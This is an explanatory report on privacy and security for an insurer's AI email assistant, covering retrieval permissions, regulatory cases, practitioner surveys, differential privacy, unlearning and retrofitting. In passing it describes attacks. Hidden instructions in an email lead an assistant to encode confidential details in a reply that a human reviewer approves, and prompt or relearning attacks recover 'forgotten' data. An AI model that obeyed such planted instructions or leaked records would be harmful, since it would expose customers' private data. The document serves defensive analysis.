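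The insurer could replace the real names and details in its letters with invented ones, train the model on those letters to learn tone and structure, and have it look up the facts of a claim in the database. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, recommends this kind of masking where possible. A masked letter about an unusual accident may still identify the claimant, and Bhatt and colleagues note that masking comes with no formal guarantee. Before development, the insurer should decide what the model will learn from letters and what it will look up, because engineers cannot simply delete a letter from a trained model.

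### Leaks from the system around the model

Looking records up is safer only if the lookup respects permissions. To let the assistant search by meaning, a developer usually copies the documents into an index, splits them into passages, and stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its content. The index does not include the original folders' permissions unless someone copies them too. Without them, a customer who asks how the insurer handles whiplash claims may get an answer based on a stranger's medical report, because that report was the closest match.

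Leakage also depends on when the system checks permissions. Many systems fetch the best-matching passages first and then discard those the user may not see. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, cites a test in which this approach still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. It is safer for the database to apply the permissions during the search, so that forbidden passages never leave it. The survey cites another study in which this cut leakage between separate customers of one system from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, but that is a difference of about two queries, too few to prove much. A better reason to trust the design is that the database applies the same fixed rule however the user words the question.

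Personal data can leak even when a system checks access to whole documents perfectly. The file on a collision contains the other driver's name, address and injuries, and the policyholder who asks about her claim has no right to all of that. *Protection Is Not One Event* notes that a system that never retrieves a forbidden document may still disclose too much to someone who has permission to use the document. The insurer has to decide, field by field, what each kind of sender may learn. Checking identity before the search is also not enough, because a document the user may legitimately read can carry planted instructions, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns.

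When a claims handler asks an email assistant to draft a reply, the assistant searches with the handler's permissions, so the draft can include data the customer is not allowed to see. Bhatt and colleagues therefore recommend that the assistant use only material that everyone in the exchange has permission to read. They also describe an attack that gets past human review, in which hidden instructions in the incoming email make the assistant encode confidential details in an innocent-looking reply, which the reviewer approves.

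Logs are easy to overlook because they are not part of the service. Developers record prompts and replies to trace errors, and each prompt may contain the email, its attachments and the records that the assistant looked up. The log becomes a second claims archive, which may be open to engineers who had no access to the first. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. Under that advice, a log entry that quotes a medical report needs the same protection as the report. Log entries also need an expiry date, or the log will hold details of people who stopped being customers years ago.

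If the insurer rents its model, the contract with the provider determines how long the provider keeps the prompts, whether its staff may read them, and whether it may train on them. Even a careful provider can have faults in its ordinary software. On 20 March 2023, a bug outside the language model let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The insurer could not prevent such a fault, but it could limit the damage by sending the provider only the parts of the email and record needed for the reply.

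### Violations without a leak

In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, records on about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, found that the trust had broken data protection law, even though no hacker had got in. The trust had not told patients enough about a use they would not have expected, and it had not convinced her that a safety test needed so many records.

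The trust carried out a privacy impact assessment, a documented examination of the risks to patients, only after DeepMind had the data. This was too late to reduce the number of records handed over. Denham did not impose a fine but asked the trust to sign an undertaking that included a new assessment and an audit of the trial.

The case depended on two principles that engineers can build into a system. Purpose limitation means an organisation uses personal data only for the purpose it collected them for, or a compatible one. The insurer could attach a list of permitted uses to each set of emails and have its software block any other use, such as a search by the pricing department. Applying data minimisation would have meant asking whether the kidney app could be tested on a few thousand records, or on invented ones. Both principles are easy to consider before anyone has copied the data.

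Reuse is especially tempting when the data could improve the model. The US company Luka used conversations with Replika, its chatbot that acts as a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner, to develop the language model behind it. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Italian data protection authority's decision on the service, records Luka's explanation that it took users' reactions and short fragments of their chats, removed names and other identifiers, and shuffled the fragments. Luka also argued that users who mentioned sensitive matters did so voluntarily and thereby gave explicit consent. The insurer's developers could make a similar argument about customers who describe an illness. But those customers describe it because their claim depends on it, so the disclosure is a poor basis for inferring that they agree to any other use.

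The authority blocked Replika in Italy in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing by the date of the block, and that the service did not check users' ages although Luka said it excluded minors. *AI*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, lists data minimisation and data protection by design among the rules Luka broke. The authority left the legal bases for processing across the model's whole life, including training, to a separate inquiry, so the fine does not settle whether shuffling the fragments was enough. Its published decision lists an appeal as pending.

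In November 2024 the same authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, partly because the company had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it began to process personal data. The Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026 because the authority no longer had jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European Union establishment in February 2024, so the Italian authority should have passed the unfinished case to Ireland. The finding about training therefore has no legal force in Italy, but *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy*, a legal commentary on Diritto.it, points out that the court did not rule on the substance of the complaints.

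Deletion also causes problems if nobody planned for it. In June 2023 the Italian authority set several conditions for Replika's return to the country, including a simple way for users to request the erasure of their data. The insurer may receive such a request from a former customer, and by then a single email from her could exist in five places.

| Where the email is | What the insurer must do to delete it |
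|---|---|
| Inbox and claim file | Delete the email, unless the law requires the insurer to keep the claim record. |
| Retrieval index | Remove the passages and their numbers, which is possible only if the index notes which email they came from. |
| Logs of prompts and replies | Search the logs for her details, or wait until the entries expire. |
| Model provider's storage | Rely on whatever the contract says about deletion. |
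| Fine-tuned model | In most cases, train the model again without the email. |

The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further and ordered companies to destroy models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and promised to delete the pictures of users who closed their accounts. According to the Commission, it kept them and also used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The 2021 order required Everalbum to delete the former users' photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers accepted similar terms over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that the Commission said had collected children's data without proper notice to parents or their consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the Commission could impose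 these terms on a company that contested them. If a regulator applied the same remedy to the insurer, the insurer would have to rebuild an assistant trained on the letters, while an assistant that looked them up would only lose access to them.

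## Why do AI projects leave security and privacy out?

The insurer's team let strangers read other customers' policies without deciding to, because its members wrote down what their managers had asked for and nobody had asked about attackers. In at least six studies published since 2020, people who build or protect machine-learning systems describe how projects come to leave such questions out. The studies are small, and they are partly out of date because most were done before companies began to build agents. They also cover poisoning, evasion and other attacks on models more than prompt injection. They are still useful on causes, because a team can leave security to another department whatever kind of model it uses.

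### What practitioners told researchers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews at 28 organisations with the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. All 28 organisations considered the security of AI systems important to their business, but only 6 were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 out of 28, which does not match its results.) Most of the organisations worked in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, and all of them knew Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle from ordinary software but had not yet extended it to models.

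Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed people online in 2020 and analysed 83 questionnaires, excluding those from students. The questionnaire explained four attacks, and 24% of respondents had heard of none of them. About two-thirds thought it important or very important to secure their models, but they scored hardly any better on awareness of attacks and defences (correlation 0.07). Only 94 of the 1,471 people who opened the survey finished it. The researchers paid nobody and announced the subject beforehand, so people interested in security were probably more likely to finish, and awareness in the field may be even lower.

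Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), having them draw their systems and talk through possible threats. The participants often mixed up attacks on models with ordinary security. Someone might begin by describing evasion and finish with cryptographic keys. But they also tended to describe whole chains of components, while most academic research looks at one model in isolation. Describing the whole chain is a better starting point for scoping, because an attacker can enter anywhere in it.

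*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), the largest of the six studies, had 139 respondents. Of these, 24 said someone had got around one of their AI systems, but only 5 described an attack on the machine learning itself. The other replies described data breaches or ordinary attacks, or were too vague to classify.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* to find out why defences are missing. They recruited participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and did not mention security in the advertisement, so interest in the subject should have had little effect on who applied. Nearly half had not known about attacks on machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence. Freelancers on Upwork may differ from other practitioners, and this group was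 mostly young and male.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network. They conclude that people with a background in security worry more about attacks on machine learning, but that a background in machine learning makes no difference. Their data barely support this. Of the 7 participants with some education in security, 1 called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with 3 of the 5 without. The paper reports 0.035 from Fisher's exact test, which measures how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least this unusual. But 0.035 is the probability of this one pattern. The test also requires adding the probabilities of all equally or less likely patterns, which gives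 about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Grosse and colleagues have better evidence that knowledge matters. The 40 respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about each attack than the other 99 and reported more protections. But the researchers point out that knowledge may have caused the concern, or concern may have led people to learn about the attacks.

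### How the requirement goes missing

Many people who build models think security is someone else's job. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Others thought the security programmer, the IT staff or the owner of the company should protect a model. A participant who worked in banking had never done a project with the security team. Boenisch and colleagues also found companies of every size where nobody was responsible for securing models. The insurer's security department would probably protect the network and staff accounts, and the claims project team would assume that this covered the assistant, so neither would ask whether the assistant should follow instructions written in white text in an invoice.

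Work inside a project can be just as divided. One data scientist interviewed by Mink and colleagues trained models on data from the client but did not help check it, and a data engineer knew little about the models others would build from the data. Poisoning happens during data collection, but its effects appear only once the model is in use, so each team sees at most part of the attack.

Practitioners also have little reason to learn about attacks on models. Mink and colleagues found that they learn what their tasks, compliance courses and degrees require, which seldom includes these attacks. Company courses dealt with passwords and phishing. Clients and managers often write the project requirements, and participants doubted that they would know or worry about such attacks. Only one of the 21 participants, a defence contractor, recalled an assigned task that explicitly included them, and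 even there the team often had to raise the matter with its clients. The attacks are left out of the scope because engineers wait for a requirement that the people writing it don't know to include.

Privacy, at least, is a legal requirement in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. But when Boenisch and colleagues asked 64 practitioners in the EU how the GDPR had affected their machine-learning work, most reported no change. Those who handled personal data reported more change than the rest, though still not much. The changes mainly concerned storage, access, anonymisation and documentation, and one respondent thought the law mattered more for collecting data than for training a model. People who worked directly with personal data were not significantly more aware of attacks and defences than those who did not. A team can therefore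 follow the rules for its database and still train a model that memorises the data in it.

Companies also judge projects mainly by how well the system performs. When Bieringer and colleagues asked participants which goals were on their companies' AI checklists, 13 of 14 named performance, 7 privacy and 6 security, although the researchers caution that not every goal applies to every product. Mink and colleagues' participants described the pressure behind such priorities. One said that projects were "squeezed into very short time intervals", which left no time for defences. Another thought that adequate protection would take three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate. One participant expected a bank to refuse them for that reason, while another thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the project.

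The insurer's five-minute target has the same bias, because it counts the delay when a claims handler checks a reply but not the leak the check prevents. Ordinary testing is unlikely to correct this. The tests that Mink and colleagues' participants described mostly used odd formats, negative numbers or complicated sentences, which reveal accidental errors more readily than weaknesses an attacker would look for. Only one participant had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored for attacks afterwards. One participant promised colleagues a treat if they could break a model, which suggests that some teams would enjoy this kind of work.

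Some systems begin as experiments, where leaving security out may make sense, and then go into use with the same settings. A respondent to Boenisch and colleagues' survey had never thought about securing models, mainly because they were "research oriented rather than production oriented systems". The researchers suggest that many companies were still building proofs of concept, in which security and data protection come second. This cause has the least evidence, because none of the six studies followed a prototype into daily use, but it is easy to imagine at the insurer. A developer tests the assistant on 200 old emails, using a personal login that opens every policy record. The replies are good, the manager wants to launch within a month, and the assistant goes live with the developer's login.

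Many teams also rely on their suppliers for security. Ten of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues studied used machine learning as an online service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts were used to well-tested libraries in ordinary software, so they assumed that free toolkits from large companies had already withstood attacks of this kind. In Boenisch and colleagues' study, one respondent hoped that the default settings of Google's and Amazon's cloud services would protect both models and data, and another had responded to the GDPR by ticking some boxes in Amazon's settings.

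This trust is partly justified. A supplier can train a model to resist injected instructions far better than the insurer could, and it can protect its own servers. However, the supplier does not know that a garage may see the repair invoice but not the medical report, so the insurer has to set and enforce that rule.

### When was the omission reasonable?

Some practitioners leave attackers out because they do not expect any, sometimes correctly. Half of Grosse and colleagues' respondents thought an attack on their AI systems within the next year was unlikely, and only 17% thought it likely. The attacks they had seen give this view some support. Of the five attacks on machine learning they described, three were evasion and two were poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one poisoning case,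 the attackers were insiders. A partner's employees, who labelled the training data and felt threatened by automation, stalled or sabotaged the work.

Practitioners were more concerned about ordinary security problems than about attacks on machine learning. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents about their main security challenges before describing any particular attack, and counted 35 mentions of ordinary security and 21 of attacks on machine learning. A security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that such attacks looked "futuristic" compared with targeted phishing and malware.

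The available defences were also disappointing. Mink and colleagues explain that attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many of the practical ones, while defences with mathematical guarantees often make models less accurate or more complex. They don't prescribe particular defences, but recommend that companies begin with light monitoring and give someone clear responsibility for the risk. In 2021, a company with a small security budget was probably right to spend it on phishing.

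Respondents who called an attack irrelevant often gave reasons that would belong in a threat model. When asked about poisoning, 14 said that outsiders could not reach their training data, and 8 doubted that anyone would bother to try. Grosse and colleagues accept that not every attack applies to every system, and conclude that a threat model should always consider the specific application and how people use it. For example, the foundry that used CRISP-DM to study its casting defects could reasonably do little to prevent evasion, as long as only its own staff and machines supplied the data.

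Other reasons were mistaken. Five respondents dismissed evasion by pointing to their training data, which evasion does not alter. An attacker can develop deceptive inputs by sending queries to a model and studying its answers. But one of Mink and colleagues' participants, whose company let outsiders send inputs to its models, believed that evasion required breaking into the company's internal systems.

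Reasons for leaving out security and privacy can hold for an isolated model, but they fail when a company connects the model to private records and gives it tools. The table lists four reasons that practitioners gave Grosse and colleagues and applies each to the insurer's assistant.

| Reason to expect no attack | Where it can hold | The insurer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot alter the data. | A company trains a model on clinical studies that it runs itself. | Anyone can send an email or an attachment. |
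| Nobody would gain from an attack. | A foundry predicts its own casting defects. | A fraudster could obtain a payout or another customer's records. |
| Outsiders cannot question the model. | Only a few analysts use it. | It replies to everyone who writes. |
| The data are not sensitive. | The training data are already public. | The assistant reads policy records and possibly medical reports. |

A person usually reviews an isolated model's output before it has consequences. An analyst can ignore an absurd sales forecast, but the assistant sends its reply to the fraudster before anyone at the insurer has read it. The attacker also needs less skill, because anyone who can write a persuasive paragraph can attempt prompt injection, while evasion often requires many queries or some knowledge of the model. Both differences make the insurer's omission much harder to justify than the same omission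 in a forecasting project, even if attacks remain rare.

Some of the protections the insurer needs also have fewer drawbacks than the ones practitioners rejected. A database tool that returns only the sender's own records does not alter the model, so it does not reduce accuracy, and it requires no expert in attacks on machine learning. In Boenisch and colleagues' survey, access control was among the most widely used protections, while methods for protecting privacy in models were among the least familiar. Many teams could therefore already build the tool if someone asked for it.

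A short note in the scope takes little effort, even where attackers are unlikely. The foundry could write that only its own staff and machines supply data to the model, and that the team will reconsider security if this changes. If the insurer had started with an experiment on old emails and recorded a similar condition, the team would have had a reason to reopen the scope when it gave the assistant a public email address.

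## Can the missing protections be added later?

Suppose the insurer finds out a month after launch that its assistant has sent one customer's policy details to another. Nobody wants to start again, so the manager asks the developers what they can add to the running system. Engineers call it retrofitting when a team adds a protection after it has settled the design or built the system. Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, warned of the dangers of retrofitting in a June 2023 speech, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* (2023). Those dangers are much greater for some protections than for others.

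Whether a protection can be added later depends largely on where it acts. Developers can put a limit, a filter or a log around a finished model in a few days, because the model and its tools keep working as before. They can't add protection this way when the weakness comes from the model's training data, its training method, or which component has the authority to release a record.

| Protection | What the insurer has to change | What stays unrepaired |
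|---|---|---|
| Limit on emails per sender | A setting on the mail server | A fraudster can write from many addresses. |
| Log of requests and replies | A few lines of code | Nobody can reconstruct what happened before the log began. |
| Filter on incoming text | A program in front of the model | Attackers can reword their instructions. |
| Narrower database login | The assistant's account, and any feature that relied on wide access | Records that have already gone out stay out. |
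| Identity check in the database tool | The tool, and the way customers prove who they are | Customers who cannot prove it need another route. |
| Different or masked training data | The model, through a new training run | The old model may already have disclosed details. |
| Training with a privacy guarantee | The model, through a new and less accurate training run | The guarantee does not cover the old model. |

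Even the easy protections are less useful or harder to add later. If the insurer starts logging only after the first complaint, it can investigate the next leak but not the one that prompted the complaint. It may then have to warn every customer because it cannot tell whose details leaked. Permissions are easy to narrow only while nothing depends on the wider ones. By the second month, claims handlers may be using the assistant to compare all the policies in a household, and they will object when narrower permissions prevent this.

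Taking authority away from the model is harder. At present the model decides which record to open, and the database tool opens it. To change that, the developers need a reliable way to verify who wrote the email, because a sender's address is easy to fake. The insurer therefore needs a login page or a one-time code, new wording in its letters, and a procedure for customers without a phone. A reply that waits for a code may also miss the five-minute target. The software change is small, and most of the work is in revising everything people built on the assumption that an email address was enough. Several known design patterns keep authority away from a model that reads outsiders' text, and all of them are easier to choose before the tools exist.

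### Differential privacy

The strongest known protection against memorisation and membership inference is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. For the insurer, the computation is training. Call the training procedure M, and let D and D′ be two collections of claims letters that differ by a single letter. Training involves chance, so the same letters can produce many different models. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

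P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far one letter can shift the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1, for example, the letter can make a result at most about 11% more likely. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for rare results that break this limit.

The definition limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose δ is zero and the attacker initially thinks a claimant's letter is as likely to be in the training data as not. The attacker examines the model and calculates the probability of getting that model with the letter, p, and without it, p′. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's confidence that the letter was there is now p / (p + p′). Since p is at most e^ε · p′, this confidence cannot exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The limit is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

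In theory, a guarantee with ε = 8 rules out very little. Real attacks may be far less successful than the guarantee allows, judging by Hayes and colleagues' modest results against unprotected models trained in a single pass. But a team that wants to rely on the guarantee, rather than on attackers' limitations, needs a small ε.

The usual way to train a model under this definition is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each (the change to the parameters that would make the model fit that example better), and applies the average. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) describes what DP-SGD does differently.

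1. It clips each example's gradient. If the gradient is longer than a chosen limit C, the program shrinks it to length C, so that no single letter can push the model further than that.
2. It adds random noise to each batch update. The noise has a standard deviation of C × σ, and the noise multiplier σ largely determines how strong the guarantee will be.
3. It accounts for the total. Every update reveals a little about the letters in its batch, so software adds up the loss over the whole run and reports it as ε and δ.

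All of this happens during training. After an ordinary run, nobody can tell how far a particular letter moved the parameters, so the amount of noise needed to hide it is unknown. To get the guarantee, the insurer has to discard its model and train again. That is feasible for a modest fine-tuning run on claims letters but very expensive for the supplier's original model.

Private fine-tuning protects only the data used in the fine-tuning. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) warn in *VaultGemma* that it does not erase what the original model had already memorised, and that calling the resulting model "private" can create a false sense of security. This matters less to the insurer, whose letters appear only in the fine-tuning data.

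The insurer also has to decide what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single letters at ε = 2 and a claimant wrote six, the guarantee for all six together weakens to ε = 12, and the ceiling on an attacker's confidence rises above 99.99%. A guarantee per customer would avoid this, but only if the team tracks which letters belong to whom before training starts.

### What private training costs

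Sinha and colleagues at Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, from scratch with DP-SGD. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with a δ of about one in ten billion, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They then tested whether the model would continue about a million samples of its training text. They detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some of its training text.

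VaultGemma's protection came with a large drop in performance. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2 against 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, it scored 39.1 against 61.0. Some of this gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

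Training also needed batches of about 518,000 sequences on average. The noise added to each update stays the same size regardless of batch size, so larger batches reduce its relative effect. The team used 2,048 specialised chips and shortened the sequences to save computation. A company with a few thousand letters has too few examples to reduce the noise's effect this way.

Lower accuracy also means more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They chose GPT-J because its original training data are public and end in 2020, which let them test it on articles it had never seen. They asked each version to write articles on given topics, split the text into claims, and had a program check each claim against the real article.

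| Model | Supported claims, AI topics | Supported claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On AI topics, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not improve the model's knowledge. The gap between ordinary and private training was statistically significant except on AI topics at ε = 16. Human annotators who checked a sample of the AI articles also found more unsupported claims in the private model's text. VaultGemma did worse, with 39.5% of its claims on science topics correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that had probably never seen the articles.

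Where the private models had failed to learn something, they could write a fluent but wrong sentence, because noise spreads a model's predictions over more candidate words, including wrong ones. Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model on invented facts, repeated up to 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even after 900 repetitions.

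That failure matters little if the insurer uses its letters only to teach the model tone and structure. Ramesh and colleagues also found no significant damage to GPT-J's existing knowledge. Private fine-tuning is much less suitable if the team expects the model to retain rare policy terms.

More engineering will narrow the gap but may not close it. Ertan and van Dijk proved that when training makes one pass through shuffled data in M updates, either the noise level σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or the strongest attacker allowed by the definition of differential privacy keeps a substantial advantage. For 1,000 updates, the limit is 0.27. With less noise, that attacker could tell whether a letter was in the data at least 72% of the time. In their experiments, noise at the limit already reduced accuracy substantially. But the attacker in the proof sees every noisy update, while a stranger who emails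 the insurer sees only replies. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limitation to that assumption, not to DP-SGD itself.

They also point out that most DP-SGD software shuffles the data but calculates ε as if it had drawn each batch independently, which can make the guarantee look stronger than it is. A buyer who sees "differentially private" in a brochure should therefore ask for ε, δ, the unit of protection and how the supplier calculated them. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) can help the buyer judge the answers.

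### Machine unlearning

If the insurer has already trained on everything, the obvious repair seems to be machine unlearning, which aims to make a finished model behave as though particular data had never been in its training set, without the expense of training it again. Researchers developed it partly in response to the right to erasure in privacy law. One common method is to reverse the usual training objective, adjusting the parameters to make the unwanted text less likely, and then check that the model still performs well on everything else.

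Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that a model can pass those checks and still hold the information. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, showed that some methods may fail against simple changes to the prompt. According to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a model may appear to have forgotten something in standard tests but reveal it when a user rephrases the question, asks it to play a role or injects instructions. Research teams have also tested their methods with different models, data and measures, so a buyer cannot easily compare the results.

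*SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, reports an experiment in which attackers recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by searching for character strings to add to the prompt. That figure probably overstates the problem because, according to the review, this search can also make a model produce facts it has never seen. Some of the 54% may therefore not have come from the model's memory.

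Evidence from further training is stronger. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger, who retrained models after unlearning and recovered more than 88% of the removed knowledge. According to *SoK*, the retraining used facts independent of the recovered ones, so the models cannot have learned the answers from the retraining. Other experiments brought knowledge back by fine-tuning on related but harmless data, or just by storing the parameters at lower precision, which companies do to save memory.

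A stranger who can only send emails cannot retrain the insurer's model, but the insurer might fine-tune it on new letters every year and could unknowingly bring back a deleted claimant's details. The benchmarks in this research mostly test the removal of invented biographies, hazardous knowledge or copyrighted text, so they don't settle how well unlearning works on a single letter. Until better evidence exists, the insurer should treat unlearning as a way to make disclosure less likely, and retraining without the letter as the way to delete it. Retraining will be far easier if the team has kept the training data, the settings and a record of which letters were used.

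### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a defence against evasion. Developers look for small changes to an input that make the model err, then train the model on the changed inputs with the correct answers. They repeat the search throughout training because each round changes the model's weak points. For the insurer's sorter, this would mean rewording impostors' emails until the sorter misclassifies them as routine, then training it on those emails with the correct labels.

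The search multiplies the computation needed for training. In experiments published in 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained an image classifier on small photographs using seven search steps for each batch, so each update took about eight times the usual work. Their ordinary classifier got 95.2% of normal pictures right but only 3.5% of attacked ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked pictures to 45.8%, still less than half, and lowered accuracy on normal pictures to 87.3%.

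Emails are a harder case because a fraudster can rewrite a whole message, while the attacks on photographs changed each pixel only slightly. Training on some rewordings may not help against others. The loss of accuracy could also push the share of emails that the assistant answers below the insurer's 70% target, because a stricter sorter will send more honest emails to claims handlers.

The insurer can still add this protection late to the sorter, a small model it owns, because retraining it might take an afternoon. It can't retrain the rented language model, so it can only choose a supplier that trains its models to resist manipulation and check how often the chosen model refuses legitimate requests.

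### Do late fixes cost a hundred times more?

Advocates of early security often cite figures for how much more an error costs to fix later. In the best-known version, an error that costs one unit to correct during design costs 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing, and between 60 and 100 after release. In *Rubric*, a set of online research notes, Laurent Bossavit traced these figures to the author Roger Pressman, who cited 1981 course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Bossavit found that the institute was a training programme for IBM's staff, not a research body. Any project data behind the ratios would date from 1981 or earlier, and nobody has produced them.

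The figures still spread. In a companion note, Bossavit traces them to *Security Metrics*, a 2007 book by Andrew Jaquith that cites the course notes as a "monograph". Another author reprinted a table in which an architecture defect costs $1,000 to fix right away and $15,000 during system testing. He later withdrew the table as "completely false" in *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development* on sicpers.info.

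The general idea that delayed issues are harder to resolve has a better source in the software engineer Barry Boehm, who analysed data from large projects of the 1970s. Wilson (2021), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, accepts that Boehm's analysis was careful for its time. Wilson found the steep curve illustrating this idea in all four of the undergraduate textbooks he still owned, but he no longer believes it.

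He changed his mind because of a 2016 study in which Tim Menzies and three co-authors examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. For each defect, they recorded the stage at which it arose, the stage at which developers removed it, and how long the repair took. They found no general increase in repair time with delay. Requirements errors took a median of 13 minutes to fix when developers caught them in a requirements review and 24 minutes when they caught them in system testing, but the researchers could not distinguish this difference from chance. The largest reliable increase in median repair time was threefold.

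This is good evidence against a universal multiple. It has less to say about the insurer's problem, for reasons that lie in the data.

- The projects were small. The median team had six people and worked for about two months.
- The records stop before delivery, so they contain no repairs to a system that customers were already using.
- About a quarter of the repairs concerned documentation, and the researchers did not separate serious defects from trivial ones.
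- All the teams used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method in which developers review their work at every stage. The newsletter Computer Things raised this objection in 2021.

The most important difference is that a defect enters such records only when someone notices that the product is wrong. The insurer's assistant would have passed its tests despite the omission, because no requirement mentioned strangers asking for other people's records. An average over thousands of small errors that teams found and fixed in minutes cannot show how much work it takes to change who controls a database after launch. Menzies and his co-authors accept that delay may still make defects harder to fix in systems with complex architecture.

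A little evidence supports this. The newsletter Computer Things, which calls the hundredfold study non-existent, still tentatively concludes that some bugs cost much more than others and that these tend to be design faults. In an analysis it cites by Dewayne Perry, the bugs that took six days or more to fix included unexpected interactions between features and poor performance across a whole system. The newsletter's writer had not checked the cited papers for serious mistakes, so the conclusion is only a reasonable hypothesis.

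An insurer that wants to justify early work on security should leave out claims that late fixes cost some multiple of early ones. It can list what would have to change if it made the decision later, such as the tools, the customer login, the contracts and the trained model, and ask the people responsible to estimate the work for each. The list will also include harms that can't be measured in developers' hours, such as a medical report sent to a stranger, which the insurer cannot take back.

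### Recall

Microsoft's Recall is a well-documented example of retrofitting an AI product's architecture. The feature regularly saves screenshots of a Windows user's activity so that the user can later search for anything that has appeared on the screen. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 as a selling point of its new Copilot+ PCs, and the announcement caused an uproar among security and privacy experts, according to ITPro's *Microsoft delays roll-out of Windows Recall feature after pressure from security community*. Critics had noticed that Recall did not store its information securely, according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains how it's tackling security and privacy for Recall*. A thief who got malicious software onto the computer could have found a searchable record of nearly everything its owner had done on it.

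Microsoft announced its first changes on 7 June, in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and the computer would decrypt snapshots only after the user signed in with Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft then removed Recall from the launch (Pureinfotech, *Windows 11 24H2 hits pause button on Recall AI*), and the new computers went on sale without it on 18 June.

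That September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described the full redesign. Some changes were easy, such as limiting repeated requests, filtering out passwords and card numbers, and letting users remove the feature completely. In the main change, Microsoft put the services that store, decrypt and search snapshots inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the computer's administrator cannot read. The program that shows the results stays outside, and the design treats it as untrusted. It receives only what the user has asked for, after the user has proved who they are.

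The most visible effect was delay. Vivian Voss, a software blogger, dates the test release to November 2024 and the general release to April 2025, ten months after the planned launch. Microsoft's security team spent months on design reviews and attempted break-ins, and an outside firm did a second review. Users now have to enrol a face or fingerprint before they can search, and confirm their identity again when the authorisation expires. Recall is also now off by default, so many owners of the computers it was meant to help sell will never use it.

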